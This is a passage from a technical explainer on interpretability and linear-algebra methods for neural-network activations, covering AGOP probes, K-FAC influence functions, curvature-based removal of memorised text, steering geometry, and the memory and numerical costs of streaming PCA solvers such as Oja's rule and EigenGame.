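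LIB brought little improvement in language models. In GPT2-small, LIB's first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and PCA found nearly the same ones. Most of the other directions the researchers examined had no clear meaning. With either method, they could remove 80 to 95 percent of connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB's small advantage over PCA was noisy. The advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, for which they used more data. They suspect that LIB fails because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions, an assumption that superposition would violate.

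Computing the Jacobians also limits how much data LIB can use. A backward pass, which computes gradients, differentiates only one number at a time, and in a transformer every token can affect every later one. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the work by giving each token's output a random sign and differentiating the sum. On average, the square of that gradient equals the sum of the squares of the separate gradients, because the cross terms cancel. Even so, the Jacobians for 512,000 tokens in GPT2-small took about 24 hours on one A100 GPU, whereas the PCA step had used 51 million tokens.

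### The average gradient outer product

In statistics and machine learning, M is called the average gradient outer product (AGOP). *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces it to statistical work from 1989. Researchers who use it to find concepts usually train a separate predictor to recognise the concept from the activations, then differentiate that predictor's output instead of the language model's. The leading eigenvectors of M are then the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive, and the language model itself may not use them.

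If the predictor is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so the AGOP has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and it lies along the predictor's weights. With least-squares regression on two classes, this is the discriminant. The AGOP adds information beyond the weights only when the predictor is nonlinear. In the earlier example, two classes have equal means, but one always scores 0 and the other scores −2 or 2. The predictor x²/4 has the gradient x/2, which is −1, 0 or 1 at these scores. The gradients average to zero but their squares do not, so the AGOP finds the direction. Steering along it would be unreliable, though, because the same step that moves an activation from 0 to 2 also moves one from −2 to 0.

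Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used a predictor called a recursive feature machine. It predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training examples, where similarity falls with the distance

√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)).

M starts as the identity. After fitting the predictor, the algorithm computes the predictor's AGOP, uses it as the new M, and fits again. Distances along directions that affect the prediction therefore get more weight in the next round. The researchers trained one predictor per layer on the last token's activation, took the leading eigenvectors, and combined the scores from all layers in a final classifier.

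The table gives percent accuracy on four tests of hallucination (made-up content) with Llama 3.1 8B. The last test sorts user questions into six kinds that tend to cause hallucinations. Linear artificial tomography is the method from AxBench that runs PCA on differences between pairs.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP eigenvectors, all layers | 93.8 | 83.7 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
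| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 84.0 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| AGOP eigenvectors, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 77.3 | 80.1 | 54.5 | – |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2 | 65.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

The AGOP's lead over linear regression is generally small, and on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild it is well within the reported uncertainty of about four to nine points. The largest gain came on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests. With the best single layer of Llama 3.3 70B, AGOP eigenvectors reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for linear regression. Combining regression directions from all layers raised the linear regression score to 0.83. Labels and the combination of layers seem to matter more than nonlinearity.

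Beaglehole and colleagues steered models by adding the leading eigenvector at every layer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to restate Python programs and steered the models towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the translations from AGOP eigenvectors highest, then those from the regression methods. PCA produced no valid programs. The researchers ran 15 of the programs that had received full marks, and 14 worked. All the methods did about equally well at translating between human languages.

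This ranking differs from Sadeghi and Becker's, whose best steering directions were close to the difference of means. The two studies used different concepts and set the steering strength differently, so their results do not show which direction is better in general. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that there is no obvious reason why a direction that distinguishes English from Chinese should turn one into the other.

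According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the version of this approach published in *Science* in February 2026 covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods, places and personas. For a "conspiracy theorist" concept, the team trained the predictor on 100 related prompts and 100 unrelated ones. One of the steering vectors in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) is the same kind of eigenvector. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the sign by correlation with the labels.

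### Kronecker-factored curvature

Activation and gradient covariances together can also describe how a network's output depends on its weights. Suppose a weight matrix W maps an activation a to Wa, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the model's prediction with respect to Wa. Adding a small multiple ε of uvᵀ to W changes the log-probability by about ε(g·u)(v·a). This change is large on average only if activations are large along v and the output is sensitive to changes in Wa along u.

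The average squared effect of every possible change to W forms a matrix called the Fisher information, which approximates the curvature of the loss. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 280 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces it with two small matrices,

A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ,

on the assumption that activations and gradients are independent. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then uvᵀ is an eigenvector of the approximation with eigenvalue λμ. Each of A and G has only about 17 million entries in this example. Neither matrix is centred, so the mean activation and any massive activations affect the result.

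*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this approach to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters to estimate which training texts had made a given response more likely. This requires the inverse of the curvature matrix. Older iterative methods often need thousands of steps for each inverse, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. K-FAC does the computationally intensive decomposition once per model. The study used a corrected version, EK-FAC, which keeps the eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one instead of assuming that it equals λμ. The correction matters in transformers because the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens, which are not independent.

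To make this feasible, the study treated layers as independent and analysed only the MLPs. For a matrix with m inputs and p outputs, EK-FAC needs m/p + p/m + 1 times as much memory as the weights, or 5.25 times for an MLP whose hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream. For the largest models, the study therefore also split each layer's matrices into blocks. Searching all the training texts would still have taken as much compute as pretraining, since it needs a gradient for every text. The study instead either searched only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, or compressed the gradients of many queries so that one search could cover them all.

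Leaving out the attention layers moderately reduces accuracy, at least in small models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 0.61 with attention and 0.52 without it for a language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters. A method that computed only the dominant eigenvectors of the full curvature matrix gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per comparison as EK-FAC.

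### Memorised text in low-curvature directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used K-FAC to separate memorised text from more general abilities. They computed A and G for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens and rewrote MLP weight matrices in three layers as sums of the pieces uvᵀ. They kept the pieces with the largest λμ, up to 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest.

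Before the edit, the model reproduced nearly all of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards it reproduced 3.4 percent of them. Other abilities declined to different degrees.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
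| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning exactly but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

This happens because the ranking averages each direction's squared effect over all tokens. If changing a direction has a squared effect of 100 on one token in 10,000 and none on the rest, its average is 0.01. A direction with a squared effect of 1 on every token has an average a hundred times higher. Weights used for one memorised passage or for rare facts therefore rank near the bottom. As with low variance in the deletion test, a low average effect does not prove that a direction is useless.

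The gradients may have contributed less than the result suggests. Deleting small singular values of the weights, which needs no data, reduced recitation to 3.0 percent and damaged general text prediction slightly less than K-FAC did. Recitation of famous quotations fell to 17.5 percent with this method and 16.1 percent with K-FAC. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on quotations in the one-billion-parameter model, where it left 28 percent recited compared with 40 percent for the singular-value method, and in an image classifier trained on partly random labels. Merullo and colleagues also used texts known to be memorised to choose which layers to edit, so the full procedure still needed labelled examples.

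### A separate matrix for each example

In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel avoid this averaging by computing a Fisher matrix for each example. They approximate each matrix as a sum of shared components hhᵀ with non-negative weights. Unlike eigenvectors, the vectors h need not be perpendicular, and several components can contribute to one example's matrix.

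For a model with billions of parameters, such a matrix would have quintillions of entries, so Matena and Raffel stored a low-rank version and projected it randomly onto 8,192 or about 16,000 dimensions. They learned 512 or 2,048 components for SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks ranging from sentiment to trivia. Human and automated analysis matched components to recognisable heuristics. The method did better than gradient clustering and sparse autoencoders on predictions that combine several factors. A version that needs less computation uses only the gradient for the model's top answer. It worked about as well when there were few possible answers but missed factors when there were many.

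The researchers could also partly reverse the random projection by assuming that each component involves few parameters. Changing a component's parameters selectively disrupted the predictions associated with it, which is stronger evidence of what the component does than a label based on examples.

### The geometry of output sensitivity

The output can also be the model's whole next-token distribution. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures the effect of a small change δ in an activation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence is approximately

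½ δᵀSδ, where S = JᵀHJ.

J is the Jacobian from the chosen layer to the final residual stream. H is the covariance of the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A small step changes the prediction most along the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues. In 99 tests on 11 models, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.95 to 1.22.

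Suppose, for example, that a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, that their unembedding vectors are perpendicular and of length one, and that J is the identity. The leading eigenvector is then proportional to (2, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.375, and contrasts the most likely token with the other two as a group. The second is proportional to (0, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.25, and contrasts those two with each other. The third raises all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

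Picozzi finds a related pattern in real models. Likely tokens have to be distinguished individually or nearly so, while the remaining probability is spread over clusters of interchangeable tokens. The leading directions therefore probably contrast likely tokens with clusters of others, and need not match concepts such as sentiment. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank between ranks 2 and 80. Multiplying each token's probability by the squared distance of its unembedding vector from the weighted average predicts the eigenvalues well, with a typical error of a factor of 1.15 to 1.23 over ranks 8 to 32.

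The same matrix can reduce the side effects of steering. If q is the gradient of the quantity a researcher wants to change, the step

δ ∝ (S + γR)⁻¹q

achieves a given change in that quantity with the least disturbance to the prediction, where γR is a regularisation term. The formula has the same form as the regularised discriminant, with output sensitivity in place of within-class scatter. Picozzi reports up to a hundredfold reduction in unwanted changes compared with steps that ignore S.

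### Small steps and the choice of output

A gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the output is max(0, x − 3) and x never exceeds 2 in the data. The gradient is zero for every input, so any of these methods would discard x, yet steering x to 5 would raise the output to 2. Steering often uses steps large enough for this to matter, so researchers still need to intervene and measure the result.

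The ranking also depends on the choice of output to differentiate. Information that a model stores at one token for use several words later may have no effect on the next prediction. If S covered only that prediction, it would give this information no weight, whereas LIB's Jacobians include effects on later tokens. In the particle-collision model, a direction that moved the Z peak was useful because the researchers had chosen the muon pair's mass as the output.

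LIB, K-FAC and Picozzi's matrix all require access to the model's weights and backward passes through it, while PCA needs only recorded activations. Recursive feature machines differentiate a small predictor trained on stored activations, rather than the language model itself. They therefore need no backward pass through the language model, but their eigenvectors are not direct evidence of what it uses.

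## Memory and computing costs of exact decomposition

Even PCA can require more memory or computing time than researchers have. For n inputs with d-dimensional activations, researchers need memory for nd numbers to store the activations and d² numbers to store the covariance matrix. Decomposing that matrix then takes on the order of d³ operations. Of these three requirements, only the memory for activations depends on n.

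### Many inputs or many dimensions

Activations for a billion tokens from a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions take up about 8.2 TB at two bytes per number. Their covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 MB at four bytes each, regardless of the number of tokens. Computing it takes about 34 million operations per token. Running a model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token, so the covariance matrix of one layer adds about 0.2 percent to the computation.

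For *EigenGame*, Gemp and colleagues joined the activations from an image network's layers into vectors with 20 million dimensions. The covariance matrix would take up about 1,600 TB, roughly eight times as much as the 195 TB of activations. Decomposing it would take about two and a half years at 100 trillion operations per second. The researchers wanted only the leading 32 eigenvectors, which take up 2.6 GB.

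The number of dimensions is therefore a harder limit than the number of inputs, which is manageable by itself even when large. The table shows how quickly the requirements grow, assuming four bytes per number.

| Activations | Dimensions | Covariance matrix | d³ | 32 eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | 67 MB | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.5 MB |
| MLP hidden layer, four times as wide | 16,384 | 1.1 GB | 4 × 10¹² | 2 MB |
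| Flattened convolutional layer (64 channels, 32 by 32 grid) | 65,536 | 17 GB | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 8 MB |
| Residual stream at 32 layers, joined | 131,072 | 69 GB | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 17 MB |
| Sparse autoencoder with about a million features | 1,048,576 | 4.4 TB | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 134 MB |
| ResNet-200, all blocks joined | 20 million | 1.6 PB | 8 × 10²¹ | 2.6 GB |

One reason to join layers is that a single feature can be spread over several of them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained sparse autoencoders on joined layers for this reason. The number of parameters in these autoencoders grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the number of entries in a joint covariance matrix, and the team limited one type of autoencoder to four layers per language model.

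Comparing whole networks with CCA leads to the same problem. In their later paper on generalised eigenproblems, Gemp and colleagues compared activations with up to about a million dimensions. Solving Av = λBv exactly also takes on the order of d³ operations, and they could only check their results against SciPy, a standard Python library, on much smaller problems.

An advantage of autoencoder features is that most are zero for any given token. McDougall and colleagues aimed for 10 to 150 active features. With 50 active, a token changes at most 2,500 of the trillion entries in XᵀX, so software can skip nearly all the multiplications. Centring would replace the zeros with nonzero values, so it is better to leave X uncentred and subtract the effect of the mean separately.

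### Adding up the covariance matrix in batches

Researchers can compute a covariance matrix exactly without storing the activations. They run the network on one batch of inputs at a time, and keep a count of the rows, the sum of the rows and the sum of the batches' XᵀX matrices. After the last batch, they divide both sums by n and compute

C = XᵀX / n − μμᵀ,

where μ is the mean row. In the earlier example with two units and five inputs, the squares of unit 1's activations add up to 114 and its mean is 4, so its variance is 114/5 − 16 = 6.8, as before. Several machines can process different inputs and add their totals at the end.

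Because the totals do not store individual rows, researchers must either exclude extreme tokens before summing or keep separate totals for them. They can also compute C_within and C_between from separate totals for each class.

Training a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, requires the individual activations, often repeatedly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, for which the team saved about 22 PB of activations. Eight billion tokens at a single site in the nine-billion-parameter model took about 110 TB at four bytes per number. A covariance matrix for that model's residual stream, which has 3,584 dimensions, would take 51 MB.

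They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces the successor to Gemma Scope for Gemma 3, reports storing about 110 PB of data in total. Activations probably account for most of it, since the trillion or so trained parameters would take only about 4 TB.

Storing activations is useful if researchers expect to repeat PCA on different selections of tokens, but reading 110 TB once at 1 GB per second takes about 30 hours.

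### When there are fewer inputs than units

If n is smaller than d, the n by n matrix ZZᵀ takes less memory than the covariance matrix and gives the same components. Suppose u is an eigenvector of ZZᵀ with eigenvalue σ². Then

ZᵀZ(Zᵀu) = Zᵀ(ZZᵀu) = σ²(Zᵀu),

so Zᵀu is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, with eigenvalue σ²/n. Dividing it by σ gives it length one. For 1,000 images and a convolutional layer with 65,536 units, ZZᵀ takes 4 MB instead of 17 GB. The number of operations is on the order of n²d instead of nd², and Gemp and colleagues give the smaller of these two figures as the cost of a full SVD.

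This method also makes it easy to join layers, because the ZZᵀ of the joined layers is the sum of the separate layers' ZZᵀ matrices. With 10,000 images, ZZᵀ takes 400 MB, even for 20 million units. With the roughly 1.2 million images that Gemp and colleagues used, it would take 5.8 TB. A smaller sample of n images solves the memory problem but yields at most n − 1 components.

### Randomised SVD

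When both n and d are large, researchers can approximate the k leading components without forming either square matrix. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, describe a randomised SVD that works as follows:

1. Draw a random matrix Ω with d rows and k + p columns, where p is a small margin such as 5 or 10.
2. Compute Y = ZΩ. Each column of Y is a random mixture of the columns of Z, in which directions with large singular values tend to dominate.
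3. Find a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular, have length one and span the same space as the columns of Y.
4. Compute B = QᵀZ, which has only k + p rows.
5. Compute the SVD of B. Its first k right singular vectors approximate the leading principal components.

Steps 2 and 4 each need one pass over the data. With 20 million dimensions, k = 32 and p = 10, Ω and B take 3.4 GB each, so most of the work is reading or regenerating the activations.

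Two passes are often not accurate enough when the singular values fall slowly, because the many smaller directions together distort Y. Halko and colleagues then replace ZΩ with (ZZᵀ)^q ZΩ, which raises every singular value to the power 2q + 1. This takes 2(q + 1) passes, and q = 1 or 2 is usually enough. Activation spectra often fall slowly enough to need the extra passes. If the covariance eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent 1.2, the 64th singular value is 66 percent of the 32nd, and using q = 2 reduces this ratio to 12.5 percent.

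Halko and colleagues also prove a bound on the average error when Ω has 2k columns. For k = 32 and 4,096 dimensions, the average error is at most 66 times that of the best 32-component approximation with q = 0, 4.0 times with q = 1 and 2.3 times with q = 2. In their experience, bounds of this kind are pessimistic.

Single-pass versions suit data that can be read only once, but they cannot perform the extra multiplications. Lanczos iteration, an older method, is sometimes more accurate for the same amount of arithmetic, but it is less numerically stable and harder to run in parallel.

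### Small directions in 32-bit arithmetic

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. This can be too few for a covariance matrix, because forming the matrix squares the ratio of the largest singular value of Z to the smallest.

The centred matrix Z with rows (1, 1), (−1, −1), (0.0001, −0.0001) and (−0.0001, 0.0001) has singular values 2 and 0.0002, and an SVD of Z in 32-bit arithmetic can find both. The entries of ZᵀZ are 2.00000002 on the diagonal and 1.99999998 off it. In 32 bits they all round to 2, which changes the smaller eigenvalue from 0.00000004 to zero and erases the second direction.

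Massive activations make such losses more likely. In the earlier example, the first token had a squared length of a million and every other token had a squared length of 1. Rounding a number near a million to 32 bits can change it by 0.03, or 3 percent of an ordinary token's squared length, and the decomposition does this kind of rounding many times.

Large means cause a similar problem, because the formula for C then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Subtracting a rough estimate of the mean, such as the mean of the first batch, from every row beforehand avoids this without changing the covariance.

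Long sums can lose precision too. Once a 32-bit total reaches about 16.8 million, adding 1 no longer changes it. If a program added the squares of a billion activations one at a time, and each square was about 1, the total would stop at less than 2 percent of the correct value. Adding the squares in batches reduces the error, and a 64-bit total makes it negligible. For 4,096 dimensions, the 64-bit matrix takes only 134 MB, so there is little reason to use lower precision. A 64-bit total cannot restore digits lost when the activations were saved in 16 bits.

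Randomised SVD with two power iterations (q = 2) raises the singular values to the fifth power, so rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can also erase directions whose singular values are below about 4 percent of the largest. Halko and colleagues recommend making the columns orthogonal again after each multiplication when accuracy matters.

These losses hardly affect the first few principal components, but they can distort whitening and CCA, which scale up the low-variance directions.

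### Memory and time on GPUs

For *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen computed the spectra of feed-forward layers repeatedly during training. Each of the 12 layers in their GPT-2 model has 3,072 hidden units and two 36 MB covariance matrices, one from before the nonlinearity and one from after it. Keeping all 24 matrices on the GPU would take 864 MB. Jha and Reagen instead processed one layer at a time and cleared the memory after each, which reduced the peak to 72 MB, not counting the solver's workspace. They also kept the activations in main memory until they needed them, and computed only the eigenvalues, which avoided storing 9.4 million eigenvector entries per matrix.

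Measuring all the layers took 14.4 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, and added 1.3 percent to training time when repeated every 1,000 steps. With only 5 percent of the tokens, the measurement still took 9.9 seconds, because the time needed to decompose the matrices does not depend on the number of tokens.

Low-rank approximations saved little time and gave poor estimates. Randomised SVD with 512 components took 11.2 seconds, and its participation ratios were off by more than 90 percent. Lanczos iteration, also with 512 components, gave ratios that were off by 3.6 percent before the nonlinearity and 54 percent after it. Jha and Reagen attribute the errors to the missing small eigenvalues. This cannot fully explain the randomised SVD's errors, because Lanczos iteration did much better before the nonlinearity with the same number of components.

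Unlike the entropy-based effective rank, the participation ratio can be computed without a decomposition. It is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and that sum equals the sum of the squared entries of C. In the two-unit example, the total variance is 10 and the squared entries add up to 68, so the participation ratio is 100/68, or about 1.5.

For larger matrices, the solver's workspace can exceed the available memory even when the matrix itself fits. Many solvers first reduce the matrix to tridiagonal form, in which only the diagonal and the entries next to it are nonzero, and then find the eigenvalues of the reduced matrix. According to *Revisiting Eigenvalue-Only Divide-and-Conquer Tridiagonal Eigensolver from Algorithmic Perspective* (2026), Nvidia's cuSOLVER library needs 96 GiB for the second stage alone at 65,536 dimensions, more than the 80 GB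 on an H100 GPU. The paper's method, which returns eigenvalues but not eigenvectors, uses memory in proportion to the number of dimensions and solved one tridiagonal matrix of this size in 60.5 milliseconds. That time excludes the reduction, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or roughly 40 seconds at 10 trillion operations per second.

*Pipelined Dense Symmetric Eigenvalue Decomposition on Multi-GPU Architectures* (2025) speeds up the full decomposition by dividing it among eight GPUs. On H100s, its method was 5.25 times as fast as cuSOLVERMp, Nvidia's multi-GPU library, and 9.24 times as fast as MAGMA, another library. But because the work grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, the 5.25-fold speedup allows only about 1.7 times as many dimensions in the same time. Going from 65,536 dimensions to the million features of a large autoencoder multiplies the work by 4,096.

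## Solvers that learn eigenvectors from a stream of activations

A covariance matrix for 20 million dimensions does not fit in memory, but 32 eigenvectors of that length do. A streaming solver therefore stores only the eigenvectors. It starts with random vectors, runs the network on a small batch of inputs (a minibatch), uses the activations to improve the vectors, then discards the activations and repeats.

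### Oja's rule

Most streaming solvers build on a rule that Erkki Oja published in 1982 as a model of a neuron. Let X_t be a centred batch of b rows, and let C_t = X_tᵀX_t / b be its covariance matrix. Each step is

v ← v + ηC_t v,

where η is the step size, and the solver then rescales v to length one. It never forms C_t. It computes the scores X_t v, multiplies them by X_tᵀ and divides by b, which takes about 4bd operations.

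This update finds the first principal component because the part of v along the leading eigenvector grows fastest. With the full covariance matrix C in place of C_t, each step multiplies the part of v along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + ηλ. In the earlier example with two units, the eigenvalues are 8 and 2, so with η = 0.1 each step multiplies the two parts by 1.8 and 1.2. A vector that starts halfway between the eigenvectors is within 1 degree of the leading one after ten steps. If the second eigenvalue were 7.6 instead of 2, this would take about 180 steps.

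Each minibatch's C_t differs from C, and with a constant step size η this noise keeps v fluctuating around the true eigenvector. Solvers therefore usually shrink η over time, for example in proportion to 1/t. *Gen-Oja* (Bhatia, Flammarion and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that the error of Oja's rule falls in proportion to 1/n after n inputs, provided there is an eigengap. The error is the squared sine of the angle between v and the true eigenvector, so making a small angle ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many inputs.

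### Keeping later vectors from repeating the first

Running Oja's rule from several random starts gives the same vector each time, apart from its sign. One way to find the others is deflation, which learns the first vector, subtracts its component from every row, and learns the next vector from what remains. Deflation produces one vector at a time, and someone has to decide when each is accurate enough. Another way is to update all k vectors together and make them perpendicular again after every step. Making them perpendicular takes on the order of dk² operations and is hard to divide among machines, because each vector has to be adjusted to the others.

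Some solvers find only the subspace that the leading eigenvectors span. They maximise the total variance along k perpendicular vectors. This total is the same for any k perpendicular vectors that span the same subspace, so it cannot determine the individual eigenvectors. Recovering them takes one more pass over the data to compute each input's k scores, then a decomposition of the scores' k by k covariance matrix.

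Incremental PCA replaces Oja's rule with a series of small SVDs. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) uses it to follow a network's activations during training. For each batch, the solver stacks the k current components (scaled by their singular values), the b new rows (centred) and one row that corrects for the change in the mean. The SVD of this stack gives the new components. If the solver falls behind, the program drops batches to avoid delaying training, although the solver kept up in every reported experiment. The stack has k + b + 1 rows of length d, so the method becomes impractical when d reaches tens of millions.

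### EigenGame

Gemp and colleagues designed EigenGame so that a separate machine can update each vector. The solver adjusts the i-th vector to maximise

vᵢᵀCvᵢ − Σ (vᵢᵀCvⱼ)² / (vⱼᵀCvⱼ),

where the sum runs over the earlier vectors, j < i. The first term is the variance along vᵢ. The penalty depends on vᵢᵀCvⱼ, the covariance between the scores on the two vectors, which is zero for two different eigenvectors.

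In the two-unit example, suppose the first vector is already correct and the second lies at an angle θ from it. The variance along the second vector is 8cos²θ + 2sin²θ. The covariance between the projections onto the two vectors is 8cosθ, so the penalty is 64cos²θ / 8 = 8cos²θ. Subtracting the penalty from the variance leaves 2sin²θ. This is zero when the vectors are the same and reaches its maximum of 2, the second eigenvalue, when they are perpendicular. The objective has a similar wave shape in higher dimensions, and Gemp and colleagues prove that every local maximum is a global one.

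The method takes its name from game theory because it treats each vector as a player with its own objective. If the leading k eigenvalues are positive and distinct, their eigenvectors are the game's only Nash equilibrium (apart from their signs), meaning that no player can do better by changing its choice alone. The order of the vectors matters in practice: in a test with 50 dimensions, a version that ignored the order and penalised each vector's overlap with all the others learned at most one component correctly.

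In each update, the solver computes the scores along vᵢ and subtracts what a linear regression on each earlier vector's scores would predict. It multiplies the remainder by X_tᵀ, moves vᵢ a step in that direction and rescales it. The machine then sends the updated vector to the other machines.

### Why minibatches bias the update

The regression coefficient for each penalty is a ratio, and the solver estimates its numerator and denominator from the same batch. The average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

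The extreme case is a batch with a single input x. Let c be its score on the first vector and a its score on the second. The variance term adds ax to the second vector's update. The regression coefficient is ac/c², so the penalty subtracts (ac/c²)cx, which is also ax. The update is therefore zero for every input, and the second vector never moves. The third vector has two such penalties, so its update is −ax, where a is now the input's score on the third vector. This update pushes the vector away from directions of high variance.

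Larger batches reduce the bias. If the earlier vectors are exact and the scores are independent, the i-th vector's average step is 1 − (i − 1)/b times its correct length, where b is the batch size. For the 32nd vector and batches of 128, the step is 24 percent too short. In this ideal case the bias only slows learning. *EigenGame Unloaded* (Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) shows in simulations that when the earlier vectors are still inexact, the bias can also shift the point where a later vector settles.

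Their remedy uses a property of eigenvectors. The biased part of the penalty is Cvⱼ / (vⱼᵀCvⱼ). If vⱼ is an eigenvector of length one, then Cvⱼ = λvⱼ, and this expression equals vⱼ. Substituting vⱼ gives the new update direction,

Cvᵢ − Σ (vᵢᵀCvⱼ)vⱼ.

C now appears only once in each term and never in a denominator, so the average update over many minibatches equals the update for the full dataset. For example, the second vector's update from a single input is ax − acv₁, and its average over all inputs is the full-dataset update. The substitution is inaccurate early in training, when vⱼ is far from an eigenvector, but becomes exact as vⱼ converges.

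The result closely resembles the generalised Hebbian algorithm of 1989. That algorithm subtracts one more term, for the vector's alignment with itself, and does not rescale the vector. Without a constraint on the vector's length, the algorithm's values overflowed in the experiments.

Unbiased updates also let several machines work on the same vector. Each machine computes an update from its own batch, and averaging these updates is equivalent to computing one from a single large batch. Gemp and colleagues tested this on about 14 billion embeddings from Meena, a Google chat model. Each embedding had 2,560 dimensions, and together they took up 131 TB. With 32 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), the unbiased version recovered 256 eigenvectors in 2 hours 45 minutes, after seeing roughly half the data. Adding TPUs did not improve the original version.

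This test shows that the method scales with the number of inputs, but the problem did not require a streaming solver. At 2,560 dimensions, the covariance matrix is small enough to add up in batches. The researchers computed the exact answer this way in 1.5 days on one machine, and the work would be easy to divide among many.

### Principal components of a whole image network

In the ResNet-200 analysis, the covariance matrix was too large to compute. Gemp and colleagues ran this image classifier on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and joined the outputs of all its residual blocks into one vector per image, with about 20 million dimensions. The full table of activations would take up 195 TB. They used the original EigenGame, with one eigenvector on each of 32 TPUs. Each TPU also had its own copy of the network and its own stream of images, processed 128 at a time. Computing the 32 components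 took about nine hours.

Each component has an entry for every unit, so it shows which parts of the network vary together. The researchers divided the network into five blocks. Compared with the other leading components, the first had very small entries in the block nearest the input and larger ones in later blocks. They suggest that the first component captures the variation that best distinguishes classes, and that early blocks contribute little because they detect simple visual features.

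They did not test this interpretation against the class labels. In the smaller ResNets that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the dominant component reflected background colour instead.

For the first stage, they averaged each component over its 64 channels to get a 112 by 112 image. Later components looked like filters for edges and spots, including Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel stripes. This resemblance is weak evidence of what the network has learned, because smooth data such as photographs produce wave-like components anyway. A comparison with an untrained network or the raw images would help show whether the patterns come from learning or from the smoothness of the data.

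The numerical evidence is stronger, though still indirect. The penalties averaged 2.5 percent of the variance along each vector, so the scores on different vectors were almost uncorrelated. Gemp and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors are eigenvectors, but small penalties alone cannot establish that the solver found the right subspace, because any subspace has a perpendicular basis with uncorrelated scores. A more direct check would be to compute Cv for each vector v in another pass over the data and measure its distance from λv.

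They also analysed a smaller network, ResNet-50, whose activations took up 24 TB. For a reference solution, they ran Oja's rule slowly with deflation, then compared pictures of its components with those from EigenGame. EigenGame found 25 components in two hours, with three passes over the data. Frequent Directions, which repeatedly compresses a small summary of the data with an SVD, took nine hours by an estimate that favours it. It failed on ResNet-200 because its final SVD was too large to run.

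In tests small enough for an exact solution, Gemp and colleagues usually counted how many components in a row, starting with the first, were within 22.5 degrees of the true ones. This is a loose standard, since a vector 22.5 degrees off has 15 percent of its squared length perpendicular to the true direction. In the 50-dimensional test, EigenGame also met a stricter limit of about 5.6 degrees.

### Two matrices at once

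The generalised eigenproblem Av = λBv is harder to solve from a stream because it involves maximising a ratio, vᵀAv / vᵀBv, and noisy estimates of the denominator bias the ratio. For example, if the variance vᵀBv is 2 but minibatches estimate it as 1 or 3 equally often, the estimates are right on average, but their reciprocals average 0.67 instead of 0.5.

In their extension of EigenGame to this problem, Gemp and colleagues remove B from the denominators in two ways. For the first vector, the gradient of the ratio is proportional to

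(vᵀBv)Av − (vᵀAv)Bv,

divided by (vᵀBv)². The divisor changes the length of the step but not its direction, so they drop it. Each remaining term is a product of two averages, which the solver estimates without bias by using independent batches for A and B.

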